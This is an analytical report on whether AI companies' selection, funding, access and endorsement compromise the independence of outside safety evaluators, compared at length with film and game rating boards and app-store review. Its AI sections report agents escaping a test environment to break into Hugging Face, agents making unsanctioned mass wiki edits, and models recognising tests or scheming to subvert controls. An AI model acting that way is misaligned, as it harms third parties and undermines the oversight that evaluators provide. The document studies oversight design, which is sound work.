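# How endorsement, funding and access by AI companies affect the independence of their evaluators

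## What it means for AI companies to endorse their evaluators

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have internal evaluation teams. They also bring in outside organisations, partly for expertise they lack and partly because the public has little reason to trust what a company says about the dangers of its own product.

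The AI company being evaluated usually chooses the outside evaluator and gives it access, sometimes pays it, and then tells the public that the evaluator deserves trust. Anyone who sets up or relies on an evaluator needs to know how much these ties affect its findings.

The *rated company* is the developer whose models or practices are being evaluated. An *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests the company's models or assesses its practices. An evaluator that issues a label or grade, as film raters do, is called a *rater*. *Endorsement* is any act by which a rated company adds to an evaluator's standing, such as selecting it, citing it, partnering with it or backing it in law.

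### What evaluators test and how the public hears of it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages of testing. A capability assessment determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, a mitigation assessment determines whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for the company to go ahead with training or release.

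Outsiders can take part in either stage, and the Forum sorts their work into three kinds. In confirmation, they check what the company has already done, by re-running a test or by asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In robustness work, they use their own methods, such as trying to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the company with extra staff or rare expertise. Robustness work gives outsiders the most freedom, while supplementation is closer to contracting than to checking. A company can truthfully call any of this external testing, so a reader has to find out which kind took place.

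In a late-2025 comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5. Together they covered biological, chemical and cyber risks, deception, the automation of AI research and ways around the safeguards. None had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. One of the nine was a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so a tester described as "external" can still belong to a company with a financial stake in the developer. For the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Institute found no mention of outside testing.

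After release, anyone with an account can test the product that customers get, but an account doesn't give them access to models the company keeps for internal use, the training process, or the staff who know where the problems are. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator working inside an AI company with access to internal systems, records or staff. Several organisations took on that role in the autumn of 2026.

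Results reach the public mainly through system cards, which companies publish alongside new models to describe the tests and their outcomes. Some companies also publish risk reports, which set out the dangers they see in their models and the case for going ahead anyway. Evaluators may publish their own reports, but they have often needed the company's approval to publish work done before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system cards, including the excerpts from evaluators' reports. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own experts rated how serious the testers' findings were. So in 2025, when the public read about an outside test, they were often reading an account by the company whose model was tested.

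### The main evaluators

Nonprofits, businesses and government bodies all do this work, and a few names recur.

- METR is a nonprofit that evaluates "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, which in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a model's attempts to subvert the controls on itself or its successors.
- Transluce, as its staff explain in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour and builds tools for overseeing it.
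- Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and it leads the partnership that the company announced in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).
- Common Sense Media is a US nonprofit that reviews films, games, apps and AI products for families, and it has also been a partner of OpenAI.
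- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models for threats such as cyberattack and biological weapons.

Public money funds the two government institutes, so the companies they evaluate have no influence over their budgets. But like the other evaluators on the list, the institutes have mostly relied on the developer's agreement to get access to unreleased models.

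### Independence, capture and ordinary mistakes

Arguments about evaluators often mix two meanings of independence. An evaluator is *independent in fact* when its findings do not depend on what the rated company wants, and *independent in appearance* when a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would still trust the findings.

An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing independent, and vice versa. A scrupulous investigator who owns shares in the company may write an accurate report, but readers should not have to take its accuracy on trust. An evaluator with no visible ties may drop its hardest question because it hopes the company will invite it back. Outsiders can rarely observe independence in fact, because they would need to know what the evaluator would have written if the company had wanted something else. They can observe ties, so rules tend to focus on those.

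The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The letter does not rule out payment, but no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve for an evaluator who works on the company's premises and machines.

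*Capture* is a lasting bias in an evaluator's questions, methods or findings towards the interests of the companies it rates. It can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. It differs from honest error, which can favour or hurt the company and which evaluators normally correct when someone points it out.

Lack of skill is harder to tell from capture, because it can also bias results in one direction. An evaluator who is poor at drawing out a model's full abilities will tend to understate how dangerous the model is, which suits the company. One way to tell the two apart is to look at tests on which the company wants a high score. An unskilled evaluator should understate those abilities as well, whereas a captured one would find the model weak at building weapons but strong at whatever the company advertises. The remedies also differ, since training and better tools would not fix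 capture, and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy would not fix incompetence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives a warning that covers both problems: a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

### Four levers

A rated company holds four levers over its evaluators: legitimacy, funding, access and endorsement. Each can change a finding without anyone telling a lie.

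Companies help to create an evaluator's legitimacy, the general acceptance that it is entitled to judge, when they agree on whose verdicts will count. An evaluator that needs the industry's agreement may settle on questions that the industry already considers fair. Funding probably affects the choice of method, since an evaluator hoping for a second contract may run a quick automated test and skip a slow trial with human experts. Access affects what an evaluator reports, because it cannot report on what it never saw and may withhold a partly proven suspicion if it could lose future access by publishing it. Endorsement affects wording. An evaluator named in a company's launch announcement may write "we found no evidence of deception" when "our tests could not have detected deception" would be equally true but much less welcome to the company.

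These pairings are only the most natural ones, and any lever can work by any of the routes. Choice of question is the easiest to see from outside. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the key events and may be a sensible scope for a short inquiry. But *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier, separate episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which rogue agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. Even a flawless investigation of the week in July could leave readers unaware of those edits.

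OpenAI has since gone further in shaping what outside assessors examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication.

None of this proves that a company's influence has changed a particular finding. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states on its front page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results on internal-only models, and Transluce announced that restriction before its work began. Such disclosures don't remove a company's means of influence, but they help readers see where it might have affected the findings.

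### What an evaluator loses without the company's cooperation

An evaluator that a company rejects may see only the company's public product, and some of the worst risks arise before a product is public. This is a reason for evaluators not to refuse everything the companies offer.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is insufficient. A misaligned model could do serious harm long before release, while the company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so their behaviour in it is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. The break-in at Hugging Face happened well before the final stage of development, so a test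 at that stage could not have caught it.

Public disclosure does not fill the gap either. Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it prefers to show the evidence to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that in the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

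Apollo does embedded work and Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, so both have an interest in this argument. It is still a good argument, and there is some evidence that access does not necessarily lead to a favorable report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites a METR report from November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The findings alarmed people in the field and added to calls for new regulation.

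Evaluators, then, need some cooperation from AI companies to learn about them, but what a company may ask in return is negotiable. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want evaluators to keep editorial control and be protected from retaliation, including the loss of funding after an unflattering report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR already gives up too much, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

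### How the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published their analysis on 26 August. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

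The pledges began on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and named METR as a possible evaluator. He cited the Hugging Face incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development, and proposed using outside evaluators to verify that companies were keeping their promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. By 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories could also cite public calls for embedded evaluation from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

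Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Those talks began before the September alarm and grew out of an essay Hassabis published in July. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, but not Microsoft, signed a four-point plan with the White House that included independent audits.

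Then the companies began to name their evaluators. Anthropic had announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, and on 15 October it said that METR's access had begun. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal-style frontier AI legislation.

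People disagree about who should count as an acceptable evaluator. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the industry told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to testing their models.

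METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, because METR has nothing like a regulator's power. These objections concern METR's appearance of independence and its authority, and do not show that any of its findings were wrong.

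Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. If those links bias an evaluator, they would more plausibly lead it to overstate risks than to understate them in a company's favour. This objection is therefore different from a complaint about capture and calls for a different check.

Some people have suggested less conventional candidates. Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. According to Curi, the White House would prefer that the industry find ways to police itself. In early December it published deadlines for the six signatories. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire its own external auditor by the 31st.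 The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

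## How film and video game ratings boards get their authority

Film studios and video game publishers were once in roughly the position AI companies are in now. Politicians wanted someone to check films and games, and each industry responded by creating its own ratings board. Both American boards still operate, so there are decades of evidence on how industry-created boards turn out. Anyone judging a ratings board should first find out who created it, who makes its ratings matter and who could replace it.

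### The American film board

*Content Analysis of the MPAA Rating System* recounts that in 1915 the Supreme Court decided the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not cover films, and that regulation of their content increased. The Court reversed that decision in 1952. But in April 1968 it allowed states to stop minors from buying material that adults could legally buy, which made it possible for politicians to set age limits for films. That November the studios' trade association and the cinema owners' association launched an age-rating system of their own.

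Under the *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the studios, the head of the MPA appoints the chair of the ratings board. The president of the cinema owners' association (the National Association of Theatre Owners, renamed Cinema United in 2025) must agree to the appointment. The chair selects the raters, can end their service, and has final responsibility for every rating. The current chair, Kelly McMahon, is an executive vice president of the MPA and used to be one of its lawyers, according to the MPA's *Kelly McMahon*. The MPA calls the board an "independent division", which is fair if it means that studios have no vote on a particular film's rating, but the studios' association employs the chair.

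The ordinary raters have far fewer ties to the industry. Each must have a child aged between five and fifteen when they join, may have no other connection with the entertainment industry, and serves for up to seven years. The board keeps their names secret to protect them from pressure. Producers and distributors fund the board entirely through fees that rise with a film's cost and the distributor's income. This is a rated-party-pays system, but the fees follow a standard scale and no rival board has a label that cinemas would accept instead, so a studio can't threaten to take its money elsewhere.

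The raters watch the finished film, fill in a preliminary ballot, discuss it and agree on a rating. The categories, from least to most restrictive, are G, for all ages; PG; PG-13; R, which requires under-17s to bring an adult; and NC-17, which admits nobody aged 17 or under. The raters try to choose the category that most American parents would choose. A producer who dislikes the result can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. Every copy shown to the public must match the one the raters saw, and the board may keep a copy to check.

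Appeals can only make a film's rating less restrictive, and only by one category. Only the producer or distributor may appeal, so a parents' group that thinks a rating is too lenient cannot. Overturning a rating takes two-thirds of the votes and a finding that the raters were clearly wrong, which gives the raters some protection. But people from the film industry dominate the appeals board. Each company or organisation has one vote, so with the seven studios that belonged to the MPA in 2026, a full board would have 26 votes, and outsiders would hold at most four of them. Members must step aside when their own company has an interest in the film. The press may not attend the hearings.

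The MPA's ratings board cannot ban a film. MPA members must submit everything they release in American cinemas, but other producers can refuse a rating. Few do so lightly. Unrated films generally play in fewer cinemas, according to Jezebel's *The Cops of the MPAA's Ratings Board Are a Bunch of Moms*. An NC-17 rating also hurts a film's prospects. Television advertisements for NC-17 films generally could not run before 10 p.m., and exhibitors were reluctant to book the films, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2011). Cinema owners helped found the system, and their booking decisions make a voluntary rating almost a condition of doing business.

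This also explains why nobody has replaced the board. Several websites, including Common Sense Media's, describe the content of films in more detail, but no cinema turns children away based on their reviews. A challenger would need better ratings and many cinemas willing to act on them.

The MPA also protects its position by owning the labels as trademarks. It learned to do this after leaving its strictest label, X, unregistered in 1968. Pornographers put X on their own films until respectable distributors would no longer accept the label, and NC-17 replaced it in 1990.

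The MPA relied on its trademark again after Meta announced in October 2025 that content settings on Instagram's teen accounts would be "guided by" PG-13. No film rater had examined the settings or the content. The MPA's lawyer demanded that Meta dissociate both the accounts and its AI tools from the ratings, as Ortutay reported in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter* (2025). According to Finnegan, the MPA's law firm, Meta argued that it had checked its policies against the public PG-13 criteria and was entitled to say so. The two sides settled in March 2026. Under the terms described in the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta would use the label much less and would state that the MPA was not rating or endorsing anything on Instagram.

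### Whether the studios get easier ratings

In their 2011 study *The Ratings Game*, David Waguespack of the University of Maryland and Olav Sorenson of Yale tested whether the studios that own the ratings system do better under it. To measure content independently of the board, they used Kids-in-Mind, a website that scores films for sex, violence and profanity. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?* gives the sample as 2,404 films.

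At a given level of content, films from MPA members got more lenient ratings than films from independent distributors, as did films by well-connected producers and directors. On the border between PG-13 and R, a big-studio film was 26% less likely to receive an R. In the University of Maryland's *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson said a film with moderate sex and violence "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent distributed it. The two figures seem to describe different parts of the sample, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

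Films in the sample rated PG or PG-13 took 76% more at the box office on average than R-rated ones. This difference explains why studios care about ratings, although it is an unadjusted average and does not mean that any particular film would have earned 76% more with a softer rating.

Waguespack and Sorenson suggest that the raters may respond to a studio's power, think better of films by famous people, or typecast directors, since those with a history of R-rated work tended to get harsher ratings. A more innocent possibility is that a big studio knows the board's habits and can afford to re-edit. Removing one swear word and a few frames of blood may drop the film to PG-13 while barely changing its Kids-in-Mind score.

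Sorenson's best-known example doesn't settle whether the board favored MPA members' films. He thought *Lost in Translation*, rated R, was no more risqué than Warner Brothers' *Must Love Dogs*, rated PG-13. But Focus Features, which released *Lost in Translation* in the United States, belonged to Universal, which was also an MPA member. The statistics are better evidence. They also suggest that vetting individual raters isn't enough to secure independence, because members' films did better even though the raters were anonymous parents with no industry ties.

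In *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of Harvard examined whether the board had become more lenient towards everyone. They compared its ratings from 1992 to 2003 with content scores from two websites, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It. The Christian Science Monitor's *When an 'R' Rating Becomes 'PG'* gives the sample as 1,906 films. Content within the same rating grew stronger over the period. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004), violence rose in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films.

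Some of that apparent drift could come from the websites, if their reviewers grew stricter over the years. A later study, *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, helps address this problem because its researchers coded the films themselves. Among 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, they found drift only for violence, with films that would once have received an R increasingly getting a PG-13. The evidence for drift is therefore strong for violence and weaker for sex.

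The board can answer that its stated job is to reflect what parents think now, so if parents have relaxed, the ratings should too. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) offers some support. A polling firm hired by the association surveyed 1,502 parents in November 2025, and 83% agreed that the ratings were accurate. But among the 220 who had recently seen a film they thought wrongly rated, 72% gave reasons that amounted to the rating being too lenient, while 12% thought it too harsh.

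McMahon told NBC Los Angeles that a PG-13 film may use "the F-bomb" once as an expletive, but only 43% of the surveyed parents thought that a film containing the word belonged in PG-13. The question did not distinguish one use from many, so parents might accept the actual rule if someone explained it to them. Still, a board that claims to speak for the majority of parents ought to ask them whether they accept it.

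### The video game board

American game publishers acted under a more explicit threat. In December 1993 senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, and early the next year Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission if the industry did not set up a credible system itself. According to HowStuffWorks, the publishers formed a trade association, now the Entertainment Software Association, which created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994.

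The ESRB's raters do not play games before rating them. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends a video showing typical play and the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a category, such as M (Mature, 17 and over) or AO (Adults Only). The process usually takes about 45 minutes, according to the Allard School of Law. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that playing through hundreds of games would be impractical, because a game can last more than 50 hours and unfold differently for every player. Testers play some games after release, and a publisher that hid something can be fined up to $1 million. Games sold only online get an automatic rating from a questionnaire that the developer completes.

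Every console maker requires an ESRB rating, and so do some shops. The console makers' rule is harder to avoid than the cinemas' because an independent filmmaker can look for an art-house cinema willing to show an unrated film, but a publisher that wants to sell a PlayStation game has to meet Sony's requirement.

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* showed both a weakness in the ESRB's rating method and how strongly ratings control access to the market. When Take-Two Interactive and its subsidiary Rockstar Games submitted the game in September 2004, they did not mention a sex scene that players could not reach but whose code was still on the disc. The board rated the game M. Its published rules at the time did not require the companies to disclose the scene, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006).

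On 9 June 2005, game enthusiasts released a program, nicknamed "Hot Coffee", that unlocked the scene. On 20 July the ESRB revoked the game's M rating, and the companies agreed not to contest an AO rating. Most retailers then refused to stock the game. Take-Two put the cost of returns at $24.5 million, according to InternetNews' *'Grand Theft Auto,' FTC Settle Over Secrets*. In September the companies released a version without the scene and regained the M rating.

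The board acted within six weeks of hobbyists finding the content it had missed. The FTC did not announce a settlement until June 2006, and threatened fines only for future violations. Members of Congress criticised the agency for the delay and the limited penalty (The Washington Times, 2006). The ESRB now tells publishers to disclose locked content if it could affect the rating.

The dispute over loot boxes was about what the board counted as gambling, so better disclosure would not have resolved it. A loot box is a package of virtual items that a player buys without knowing what is inside. Critics called this gambling, but in 2017 the ESRB disagreed because the player always receives something. The definition mattered because the board reserves its AO rating for games that involve gambling with real money, and an AO had hurt sales of *San Andreas*. After pressure from a US senator, the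 board added a notice about in-game purchases in 2018 and a more specific one about random items in 2020, but neither notice changed a game's age rating.

A reasonable person could have reached the ESRB's position on loot boxes honestly, even though the board's definition protected a large source of its founders' income. Britain's Gambling Commission, which does not answer to game publishers, took the view that most loot boxes fell outside British gambling law because players could not officially cash in their prizes. Belgium's gambling regulator, however, concluded in 2018 that loot boxes in several popular games were illegal. It is more worrying that the ESRB added its warnings only after politicians became involved.

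### What happens at the till

A rating has little effect if shops ignore it. From 2000, the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to try to buy restricted products, as part of an inquiry that President Clinton had requested in 1999, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The table shows the share of teenagers who managed to buy each product, combining results from the FTC (2003), its 2005 survey of game shops and its 2012 survey.

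| Survey year | M-rated game | R-rated cinema ticket | R-rated DVD | Music with a warning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | – | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2005 | 42% | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 13% | about 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

Enforcement of game ratings went from nearly the worst to the best in about a decade. The big chains accounted for much of the improvement. In 2005, national sellers sold to 35% of the teenagers who tried to buy, while local or regional sellers sold to 63%. In 2012, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who asked. Because the two labels are similar, this difference suggests that a label's force depends heavily on the arrangements between a particular industry and its shops, and not just on how careful shops are about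 children in general.

The ESRB deserves some credit for this, but throughout the period the FTC was also publishing results by industry, and later by named chain, and no retailer wanted to come last. The surveys don't show how much each influence contributed. They also measure only whether shops obey the label. In early 2005, a shop that refused all M-rated sales to minors would have obeyed the label on *San Andreas*, even though the label was wrong.

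The results later helped the industry in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, and the majority cited FTC evidence that the voluntary system was working. The decision also removed much of the threat of legislation that had led the industry to create the ESRB. Politicians can still embarrass the board, as they did over loot boxes, but they would have a much harder time passing a law that restricts the sale of violent games.

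### Ratings with legal force in Britain and Europe

Britain went further and gave some ratings legal force. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) started in 1912 as a film industry body, and distributors still pay its fees. But cinemas in England and Wales need a licence from the local council, and the licence requires them to restrict children's admission according to the BBFC's rating or the council's own. Councils usually follow the BBFC but can overrule it. A 1984 Act made it an offence to sell most films on video without a certificate, or to sell an 18-rated video to a child.

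PEGI (Pan European Game Information) rates video games for much of Europe. European publishers set it up in 2003, and in many countries its labels are only advice. Since 2012 it has been illegal for British shops to sell a boxed game rated PEGI 12, 16 or 18 to a child below that age. Before then, the BBFC issued the legally binding ratings for the most violent games. Both bodies had argued for the job, and the government chose PEGI. A British minister could therefore replace the rater, which nobody outside the industry can do in the United States.

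In 2007 the BBFC refused the game *Manhunt 2* a certificate, so nobody could legally sell it in Britain. The ESRB rated it AO, which had almost the same effect in the United States because Sony and Nintendo did not allow AO games on their consoles. Rockstar cut the game and obtained an M rating there. In Britain it took the BBFC's decision to an appeals committee, the dispute reached the High Court, and the game received an 18 certificate in March 2008. The private restriction was about as hard to overcome as the legal one. The British process took longer, but it gave the publisher a hearing before people who did not work for its competitors.

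The BBFC and PEGI gained legal backing but still depend on fees from the companies they rate. Anyone designing a similar body who wants it to have both public authority and public money therefore has to arrange for each separately.

### The case for industry boards

One good argument for industry boards is that they can act quickly, as the ESRB did over *San Andreas*, and revise their rules without waiting for a legislature. Another is their raters' experience. The film board rates about 700 films a year, so its senior raters have seen far more borderline cases than any judge or official would.

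Parents know and use the labels. In the MPA's survey, 85% of parents were very or extremely familiar with the film ratings and 91% found them helpful. The MPA paid for the survey, which included only families who had recently watched a film, but the figures would still be high after a generous allowance for that. A label that most parents understand is somewhat useful even if a more accurate but unknown one exists.

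The argument about censorship is the strongest of these in the United States. Courts there would probably strike down many laws that gave age ratings legal force, so without an industry board there might be no common system at all. A government could also use an official ratings office against films it disliked for political reasons. In Britain, the law backs ratings without ministers deciding each case, but Britain has no First Amendment to limit such laws.

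None of these arguments shows that ratings boards treat independents as fairly as big studios. Parents can be satisfied with a system that treats small distributors unfairly, because they never see how its treatment of small distributors compares with its treatment of big studios.

### What carries over to AI

Cinemas and console makers gave the ratings boards their power by refusing products without an acceptable label. AI companies can release models on their own websites, so an evaluator's bad verdict doesn't block a model unless the company, a large customer, a distributor or a government acts on it. The industry standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed in 2026 would have origins similar to the film board's. Before trusting it, an observer should ask who would refuse a model that failed its tests.

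If an AI company can appeal a harsh finding, someone with no stake in the company should be able to appeal a lenient one. It would also help if people from outside the industry held more than four votes in 26.

The ESRB exists because senators had a bill ready, and the board acted on loot boxes when politicians took an interest again. AI companies are making their promises about evaluators while legislation is still possible. If legislation becomes less likely, evaluators may find it harder to get any terms they don't already have in writing.

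The comparison does not hold in other respects. Film raters aim to match parents' opinions, and a survey can check whether they succeed. Boards in different countries can rate the same game differently without any of them being wrong because, as Game Developer points out, cultural standards differ. But whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a question of fact, so a survey in which 83% of the public called an evaluator accurate would not show whether it was.

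Film raters and AI evaluators differ most in what they get to see. Film raters watch the whole film, which stays the same afterwards, and they can keep a copy to compare with what cinemas show. An AI evaluator sees what the company shows it, for a limited time, and the company may change the model the following month. The evaluator's position is closer to that of the ESRB raters watching a publisher's video. It is worse in one respect, because an AI company may not know everything its model can do, whereas Rockstar's programmers had written the hidden scene and could have disclosed it.

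The public got the *San Andreas* rating corrected because millions of people owned the disc and a few of them examined its contents. Nobody outside an AI company has a copy of a model that the company uses only internally, so hobbyists won't find anything the evaluator misses in it.

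## App-store review, where the rater runs the market

The film ratings board rates films, and cinemas, which are separate businesses, decide whether to act on the ratings. Apple and Google do both jobs in their app stores. Each writes its store's rules, judges apps against them and sells the ones that pass, usually keeping 15% or 30% of what users pay for digital goods. Each also competes with some of the developers it judges. Google, for example, reviews the app for xAI's chatbot, Grok, while offering its own chatbot, Gemini.

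A refusal from Apple matters more than one from Google. In most countries, iPhone users can install apps only from Apple's store, while Android phones generally allow other sources.

### From submission to removal

A developer submits an app to Apple with a description, screenshots and answers about its content. Apple's software first checks the app for malware and rule violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). Court exhibits quoted in *Inside App Review* (2021) show that one set of tools examines the code for signs of a mass-produced app, and another runs the app on test machines. In 2015 Apple used 910 rules and other criteria but told developers about only a fraction of them.

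A human reviewer then checks that the app matches its description and requests only the access it needs. A noughts-and-crosses game, for instance, has no obvious use for the camera. If Apple rejects the app, the developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. Apple can also remove an app after approving it, and Apple itself decides appeals against removal.

According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions that year and rejected 2.1 million, or 23%. It removed 166,899 apps, received 26,305 appeals against removals and restored 423 apps, a success rate of 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of these appeals concern apps it removed for fraud or illegality.

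Google's process is similar. Google relied mainly on automated checks until it added human review before publication, a change it announced in 2015. Developers can appeal rejections and removals to Google. Google reported blocking 2.36 million rule-breaking apps in 2024.

Appeals can reveal wrongful rejections but not wrongful approvals, because no developer appeals an approval. Trystan Kosmynka, who directed Apple's app review, testified in 2021 that developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections, and AppleInsider reports that he treated this as a sign of few errors. But many developers probably find it quicker to change the app than to argue. Apple learns about some wrongful approvals from rivals and journalists, whose complaints its staff used to file as "UTB", for "under the bus", according to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*.

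### A few minutes per app

Much of the public detail about app review comes from a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought against Apple in 2020. Apple had about 500 human reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week. That leaves 12 minutes per submission if every reviewer spends 40 hours a week reviewing. Some reviewers have described quotas of 50 to 100 apps a day, and Kosmynka testified that the last app he reviewed had taken him five minutes.

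The workload has since grown. *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month*, a developer's blog post, uses Apple's 2024 figures to calculate that reviewers had an average of less than ten minutes per submission. If Apple still had 500 reviewers in 2025, they would have had an average of less than seven minutes for each of that year's submissions.

These averages somewhat exaggerate the problem, because many submissions are small updates. A few minutes may be enough to confirm what a calculator app does, but not to find out everything an image generator will do with a photograph of a stranger.

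In her September 2021 ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless found that human review made iPhones safer. It was most useful against apps that trick people, such as malware posing as a popular program, because a phone's built-in protections do little once a user has been fooled into granting access. Apple's former head of review had put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the judge considered relatively small. She also found that Apple had been slow to hire more reviewers or adopt automated tools.

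Epic accused Apple of using review to hold back competitors. The same former head of review supported the accusation and said that Apple had rejected Google Voice, a calling app, on a pretext. The judge found little objective evidence beyond his testimony. Epic had access to Apple's internal documents and still could not prove the claim, which counts in Apple's favour. But that failure does not rule out bias in individual decisions, since a reviewer with hundreds of rules to choose from can usually find a legitimate reason to reject an app.

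She also concluded that Apple could keep reviewing apps without being their only seller, because it could return approved apps to their developers to distribute elsewhere. An Australian judge went further in August 2025, rejecting Apple's argument that security justified its restrictions, according to MLex. He found that Apple and Google had misused their market power. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, said the hearing on remedies was due to resume in April 2026.

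### What the rejection figures can show

Apple's best argument is that no outside body could do this much checking. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that developers had changed after approval to commit fraud, and kept more than 5,000 apps out of its children's category. A reviewer that also runs the store can remove an app everywhere at once and close the developer's account.

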